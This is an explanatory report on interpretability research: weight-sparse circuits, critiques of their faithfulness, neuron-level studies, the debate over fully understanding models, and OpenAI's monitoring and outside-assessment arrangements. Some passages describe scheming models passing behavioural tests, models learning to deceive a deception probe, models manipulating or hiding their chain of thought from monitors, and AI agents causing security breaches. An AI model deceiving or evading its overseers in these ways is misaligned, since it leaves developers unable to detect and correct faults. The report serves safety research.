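Attention is proportional to e^(query × key), so the opening quotation mark gets 0.993 of it. The mark's value is 2, so the head's output is 0.993 × 2, or about 1.99, and a positive output makes a double closing mark more likely. If the string had opened with a single mark, the value would have been −2 and the output about −1.99, which favours a single closing mark.

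The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Because there are so few connections, Gao and colleagues were optimistic that someone could understand the circuit without any examples of the task. An inspector would need to do this to find a fault that nobody had thought to test for. But even in this circuit, some of the nodes had other meanings elsewhere in the training text.

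### Counting brackets, and an error the circuit predicted

Another task was to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. In Python, a simple list needs one, and a list inside another list needs two. The model solves this in three steps:

1. Each opening bracket activates a "bracket detector".
2. An attention head averages the detector over all the text so far, and the average serves as a measure of nesting depth.
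3. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and the model writes two brackets if it is higher.

Because the model counts open brackets by averaging, it should fail on long lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. In 20 tokens of code, one open bracket gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.10, so the model gets both cases right. But if the nested list continues until the code is 40 tokens long, two open brackets average only 0.05, and the model would likely close the list with one bracket when it needs two.

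When the researchers tried this, the full, unpruned model made the predicted mistake. They could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list. More surprisingly, long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

This is the paper's best evidence that a developer can learn something useful by reading a circuit. The researchers used their explanation of the circuit to predict a fault on inputs they had not used to find the circuit, and ordinary models turned out to have the same fault. However, the fault was in a task the researchers had chosen to study.

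The bracket circuit was also much harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. They thought the circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task. They had similar doubts about their third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. This circuit's seven channels have 100 connections, and the researchers were confident only of a partial explanation.

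The three circuits read by hand were chosen because they seemed simple, and an inspector could plausibly have found only one of them without knowing what to look for.

### Bridges to ordinary models

Nobody deploys weight-sparse models, so the method is useful for inspection only if it can explain dense ones. In preliminary work on this problem, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with bridges between them. Each bridge is a pair of simple translators at one point in the two networks, one converting the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and the other converting them back.

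Besides training for accurate translation, the researchers ran hybrids that started in one model and crossed a bridge to finish in the other. They trained the sparse model and the bridges so that the hybrids gave the same predictions as the original dense model. This pushes the sparse model to do similar work to the dense model at similar depths.

The researchers tested the idea with two steering experiments on a four-layer dense model. For the quotation-mark task, they found the channel in the sparse model that stores the quote type, changed it from double to single, and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

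The other experiment relied on Python's syntax, which requires a colon after `while True` but not after `return True`. Changing one channel in the sparse model made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, although the effect was weaker.

These results show that the bridges can carry some meaning from one model to the other, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. The researchers said only that the results were consistent with editing the dense model's own representation. In both cases, a person chose the channel.

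### Why the authors called full interpretation of frontier models infeasible

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If a dense model cost $100 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Part of the reason is that AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the zeros scattered through a sparse model break up those blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the hardware for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues thought sparse models could become more efficient but could never match dense ones.

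OpenAI's researchers also had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. GPT-2 XL, the old model whose neurons OpenAI tried to explain in 2023, has 1.5 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues therefore judged it "infeasible" to use the method to "fully interpret frontier models" or to train a readable frontier model from scratch. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao wrote that the sparsity comes "at a terrible cost". He described having to train special models as a downside that he accepted because the circuits were so clean.

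An inspection doesn't have to explain a model fully. Gao and colleagues proposed two ways around the amount of computing that sparse models require, one of which is closer to inspection. They would train a bridged sparse model only on text about a narrow but important matter, such as deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. This might support a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe to use, even though it would not reverse engineer the whole frontier model. Nobody had tried this when they wrote, and they had tested their own bridges only on punctuation.

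The other proposal was to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and study them the way biologists study fruit flies. If the same small patterns of computation recur in sparse and dense models of all sizes, researchers would know what to look for in a frontier model. Some preliminary evidence supports this. The same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models to predict, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random starting points.

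The sparse models were at most as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. Gao told MIT Technology Review that an interpretable model at the level of GPT-3 might be possible "within a few years". In the same article, Elisenda Grigsby, a mathematician at Boston College, doubted that the technique would scale to larger models with harder tasks. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so even if Gao is right, the readable models will be many generations behind the ones that most need inspecting.

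Even on optimistic assumptions, Gao and colleagues expected the circuits for complex behaviour in capable models to be so large that people would need automated tools to understand them. On pessimistic assumptions, capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", a problem that more computing power would not solve.

### Do the circuits show what the model really does?

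The researchers acknowledged that their circuits fell short on causal scrubbing, a strict test of faithfulness. Under this test, if a node supposedly does not matter, replacing its value with one taken from any other text should change nothing. The circuits did better on a gentler test, which freezes nodes at their averages.

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), Jacob Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model, and on the third only some of them did.

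Drori then tried pruning on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "when" if it named a girl and "is" if it named a boy. A model should not have a circuit for this, but pruning still found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The normal version, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

A pruned circuit could also follow a different rule from the model it came from. One task used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun matches the first name. The two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the answer by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. Pruning often produced a circuit that used this shortcut. The full model did not rely on it, since it was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. An inspector who trusted the circuit would have wrongly predicted the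 model's answers to many of those same-gender sentences.

Drori blamed the pruning method, not sparse training itself. Drori also froze the removed nodes at zero, whereas OpenAI froze them at their averages, and this may have made the results worse. Freezing at zero gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that using averages would have given more faithful ones, with around 100 more nodes for the "he" or "she" task. OpenAI's bracket circuit is also better supported than most, because a prediction drawn from it about long lists held true in the unpruned model.

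*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image models and then extracted circuits. These circuits had far fewer weights than those in the original models, but only because there were fewer weights everywhere, and they had no fewer nodes. OpenAI's 16-fold figure counts edges, so part of it could have the same cause. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because Drori still found an advantage on most tasks when counting nodes, and OpenAI's models were sparse for much of their training, so they could have developed a different structure.

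### Testing one weight at a time

Pruning starts from a task, so it doesn't show what the rest of the model is for. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied individual nonzero weights without choosing a task. They tested whether a short rule could describe when each weight matters, and included a sample of weights from OpenAI's sparse Python model.

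The researchers set a weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as small programs, such as "the token is `import` or `from`". To test a rule, the researchers set the weight to zero everywhere except where the rule applied, and then only where it applied.

Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, the remaining text accounts for 10%. The score is the smaller of 90% and 100% minus 10%, so it is 90%. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 75% and applied to no more than half of the text. The reverse test, which restores the weight only where the rule doesn't apply, guards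 against overly broad rules, the main flaw in OpenAI's 2023 scores for neurons.

They then tested each rule on text that the language model had not seen:

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python model (sparse) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model (sparse) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model (dense) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

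Sparse training clearly helps. In OpenAI's model, the rules distinguished a number neuron's separate input weights for numbers of one, two and three digits. But about 85% of the nonzero weights in a model built to be readable did not pass reliably. Some of those weights may still have a good explanation, since the rules were mostly based on a token and its neighbours and could not express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". The percentages also varied by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

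Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what the weight computes. Their testing is also limited as evidence for safety inspection, because they tested the rules on text from the same kind of source as the text used to write them. They did not test whether the rules hold on unusual inputs.

### Cheaper routes to a sparse model

OpenAI hoped to extract sparse circuits from finished dense models instead of training sparse ones. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) did a version of this by replacing a model's weight matrix with the product of two sparse matrices. Each unit between the two matrices reads from only a few inputs and writes to only a few outputs, so researchers can trace it much as they would a neuron in a sparse model.

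They converted all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small, using 20.6 million tokens of text, and trained a comparison model of the same size with OpenAI's method on 2.9 billion tokens. Both models had 26.8 million nonzero weights and almost the same loss. Their circuits were about equally good on two tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit from the comparison model barely hurt performance or even improved it, so the circuit was not necessary. This is a poor result for OpenAI's method near the upper end of its range, but it is not decisive, because about a third of the comparison model's weights were nonzero, far more than in OpenAI's sparsest models, and it had no limit on activations.

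Yan and colleagues also applied their technique to Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger and more recent model, and again found smaller circuits than the alternatives did. They converted only one of the model's many matrices, so most of its computation remained as tangled as before.

Readable models can also help researchers check their other interpretability tools. For *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer language model trained on children's stories, in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer are active at a time. The weights are dense, but the neurons are unusually easy to interpret. Because the team knew which neurons the model used, they could test whether a sparse autoencoder could recover them. The match was poor, with an average similarity of 0.47, where 1 is perfect. A transcoder, a related tool trained to reproduce a layer's output from its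 input, scored 0.71.

None of this work has made a large model readable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety published a year after OpenAI's paper, still described going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters as a challenge.

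## December 2025 to December 2026: the dispute over full understanding and what OpenAI does now

On 5 December 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI announced its weight-sparse models, Leo Gao published an essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defending the goal of fully understanding neural networks. He said the opinion was his own and not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team.

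The goal was losing support. Four days earlier, in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda had explained why his team at Google DeepMind was moving away from that goal. His team had reported the disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. It now picks tasks on today's models that stand in for a real safety problem, and judges methods by whether they help with those tasks. Nanda drew on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in which simply steering the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

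Gao gave two reasons for aiming higher. One is that behaviour alone often isn't enough to determine what a model is doing. A model that is scheming, or hiding its real aims from its developers, might answer every test question as an honest model would. Gao compared relying on behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals little, so the programmer can hold on to a wrong idea for a long time. A debugger, which lets the programmer pause the program and look around, exposes many wrong assumptions at once.

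Gao's other reason is that very advanced AI will probably look quite different from current models. Developers who know why a safety technique works can better predict which changes would break it. Gao thought many pragmatic techniques would definitely break at some point, and that their users were just hoping the techniques would last long enough.

### Causal scrubbing and the score of "precisely zero"

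Nobody has a completely rigorous definition of full understanding, but Gao argued that researchers can still measure progress towards it. He proposed two kinds of measure.

For features, his measure resembles the ablation score that OpenAI used on single neurons in 2023. If the explanations are right, the model should perform as well with activations predicted from the explanations as with its real activations.

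For circuits, he proposed causal scrubbing or a successor to it. Any explanation of a circuit implies that some inputs are interchangeable, and causal scrubbing tests this by swapping them. In the quotation-mark circuit, for example, one neuron supposedly carries only the type of mark that opened the string. If so, when the model reads `print("hello`, that neuron's value could be replaced with its value from `city = "Lima` without changing the closing mark the model predicts, because both strings open with a double mark. The parts of the model outside the circuit supposedly don't matter for this task, so their values could come from any text.

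The experimenter makes all these swaps together and measures the loss. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 0.10, swapping everything at random raises it to 0.70, and making only the swaps that the explanation allows raises it to 0.25. The explanation then preserves

(0.70 − 0.25) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10) = 75%

of the model's performance. The lost 25% shows that the model uses something the explanation leaves out.

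Swapping is a stricter test than freezing, which OpenAI used to test its sparse circuits. A frozen node passes on the same number every time, while a swapped node may pass on misleading content, such as a trace of a single quotation mark from the other text. Swapping can therefore reveal small influences that freezing misses.

Gao admitted that every existing technique scored "precisely zero" on the strongest measures researchers could think of. Researchers therefore have to use weaker measures and tighten them over time. This work is unrewarding, because a result on a stricter measure may look no more impressive than an older result on a weaker one. Gao wanted the field to give more credit for rigour.

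A tool can score zero on these measures and still be useful for inspection. DeepMind's linear probe detected harmful prompts almost perfectly without explaining any part of the model. But a zero does mean that nobody can yet use an explanation of a model to rule out a fault in the parts it leaves unexplained.

Gao thought there had been progress. In 2022, researchers traced one simple behaviour of an ordinary language model to more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and did not try to explain the neurons. OpenAI's sparse models performed behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao conceded that the comparison was awkward, since OpenAI had trained new models to be readable instead of interpreting existing ones. He also wrote that neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse models were generally much harder to interpret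 than those in the published circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of individual weights later confirmed this.

His next goal was an interpretable GPT-1, from which he hoped researchers would learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2. This is a slow path to understanding for anyone who needs to inspect a frontier model by 2027.

### Can anyone understand a whole model?

A commenter on Gao's essay asked what "full understanding" meant. If it meant that a person could answer any question about the model, the commenter thought it was impossible, because a model contains far more detail than a human mind can hold.

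Even if the person looked up detail for only one question at a time, they would need all the model's detail to be certain that no hidden structure elsewhere overturned the answer. The remaining option is to settle for good but imperfect arguments. The commenter had been more hopeful about these before researchers found that models contain parts that compensate when another part is removed, and attention heads that push against the right answer. If imperfect arguments are enough, the commenter saw little reason to call the work "ambitious" rather than pragmatic.

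This objection is convincing against complete understanding, but it doesn't apply to reliable inspection, which requires known error rates rather than certainty. The commenter also liked most of the ambitious projects and thought many of them were more likely to work on future models. The disagreement was more about the goal than about what researchers should do next.

Another commenter defended Gao by pointing to a weakness of pragmatic tools. If a developer penalises a model in training whenever a deception probe responds, the model can lower the penalty by becoming honest or by deceiving in a way that the probe misses. As the developer trains more against the probe, its failure to respond becomes weaker evidence that the model is honest. Using the probe only to choose between finished models would reduce this problem but not remove it.

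With deeper understanding, the developer might be able to find and fix the cause of the deception instead of suppressing the signal. The commenter said only that such methods "may be" harder to fool, and nobody has shown that they are for a frontier model. The commenter also thought a research plan should count as "promising" if it could produce results with ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. So even this supporter's case for ambitious interpretability did not depend on results by 2027.

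### The argument that neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 neuron project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic. In an informal October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition and that most neurons in modern models are understandable.

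Cammarata began with image models. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons that detect dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

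InceptionV1's last layer also had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the model's architecture and says weak tools made the problem worse. When he used later architectural improvements but kept the same model size and training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, neurons in the smallest networks should have mixed unrelated concepts to save space. Instead, they covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. Broad neurons are a much smaller problem for inspection than neurons that respond to unrelated concepts, such as recipes and divorces.

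Cammarata's evidence for language models is more preliminary. In audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) had one main function. Another 7% or so had two related functions, and he did not yet understand 2–4%. The 2023 project had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to both better tools and newer models. Changing the activation function had already raised scores in 2023, so the model's design plausibly matters.

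He says many neurons that seem to do unrelated things grew outwards from one concept. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic.

But someone looking for a link between two concepts can often find one. Cammarata acknowledged that his percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations he includes. A better test is whether a description of a neuron predicts the neuron's behavior on new text.

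### Testing the neurons of Qwen

Goodfire published such a test on 10 November 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. They first removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in each run, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. So most of the neurons' effect comes from a small minority of strong activations.

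A small rise in loss can reflect a larger drop in ability, as it did with OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4. For example, if doubling the training compute lowered a model's loss by 3%, a 2.9% rise would be equivalent to losing almost half the compute. Average loss is also a poor measure of rare behaviour, which inspectors are often looking for.

The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits by what they do. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado also had a rare second role involving tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

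Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that any such repair could achieve.
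- A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

The third result is impressive because a vague or mistaken description would be unlikely to produce such text. The first result is weaker than it sounds, partly because random text seldom contains near misses, which is how "stop" passed as an explanation of a "don't stop" neuron in 2023. An accuracy of 95% can also produce many false alarms when the neuron is rarely active. If the neuron responds strongly to 100 passages out of 10,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, the judge would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 495, so about five out of six flags would be false.

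Goodfire has a commercial interest in this result too, but an outside team reached a related conclusion. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with an autoencoder's latents. They used gradients to estimate which neurons affect an answer. In a test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour.

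In their other main example, a model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as finding the state from the city, and could change the answer by steering them. In 2023, Huang and colleagues had failed to find any task that a single GPT-2 neuron controlled. The two results are compatible, since a group of neurons can control an answer even when no single neuron does.

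If this work holds up, inspectors could study a model's own neurons without losing the information that autoencoders lose. They would also save the expense of training a second network or a special sparse model. They would still have to work out which of a huge number of neurons and circuits point to a serious fault. Arora and colleagues tested grammar and geography, where they knew the right answer in advance.

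### Why written reasoning is no longer enough

OpenAI's leaders have not claimed to understand their models. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared the study of AI to neuroscience in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that researchers can discover small mechanisms inside a model, but that "its overall action evades a description we can fully understand".

OpenAI has mainly relied on monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Developers reward the model for good results but don't grade the reasoning itself, because grading it would give the model a direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Gao's defender raised the same concern about probes. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look acceptable.

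Pachocki reported that OpenAI's evaluations show this method is becoming less dependable, although it remains critical for studying the company's Astra models. He gave several causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve harder problems without writing anything down, which leaves a monitor with less to read.

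The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described similar changes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). It concluded that other methods could not yet fully replace visible reasoning.

Pachocki wants to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors trained directly on a model's activations. The activation monitors could be useful without a full account of the model's circuits, so his plan is closer to Nanda's approach than to Gao's. Their error rates also matter more under this plan, because they would be most valuable where the written reasoning shows no sign of a problem. He expected confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress in general.

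The summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, describes the company's protection as a combination of alignment, blocking safeguards, monitoring and sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment). It doesn't list interpretability separately, though monitoring could include it.

### OpenAI turns to Goodfire

OpenAI became more interested in interpretability after its AI agents caused security breaches inside and outside the company in the summer of 2026. While staff investigated, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with the startup Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire's investors include Anthropic. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research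 that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more useful on its own.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot with Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment.

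This arrangement could bring interpretability much closer to the models that most need inspecting. Watching a model during training might also let researchers see when a fault first appears, instead of reconstructing its history later. But the arrangement is not quite an independent audit, because OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, who are expected to use the results to make its models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work, although he was glad that OpenAI was getting the help.

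Two of the other assessors, Apollo and Transluce, have described more definite publication plans. Apollo will produce two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the non-profit will take no payment and will control its own report, subject to similar requests. However, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These terms don't necessarily apply to Goodfire.

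In September, OpenAI had also published principles for outside assessors in general, which include time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay can be sensible when a finding would help attackers, but it means the public may learn of a fault only after OpenAI has dealt with it.

Altman had promised that month to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that several safety researchers thought the pilot fell well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access, only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet existed for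 this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.
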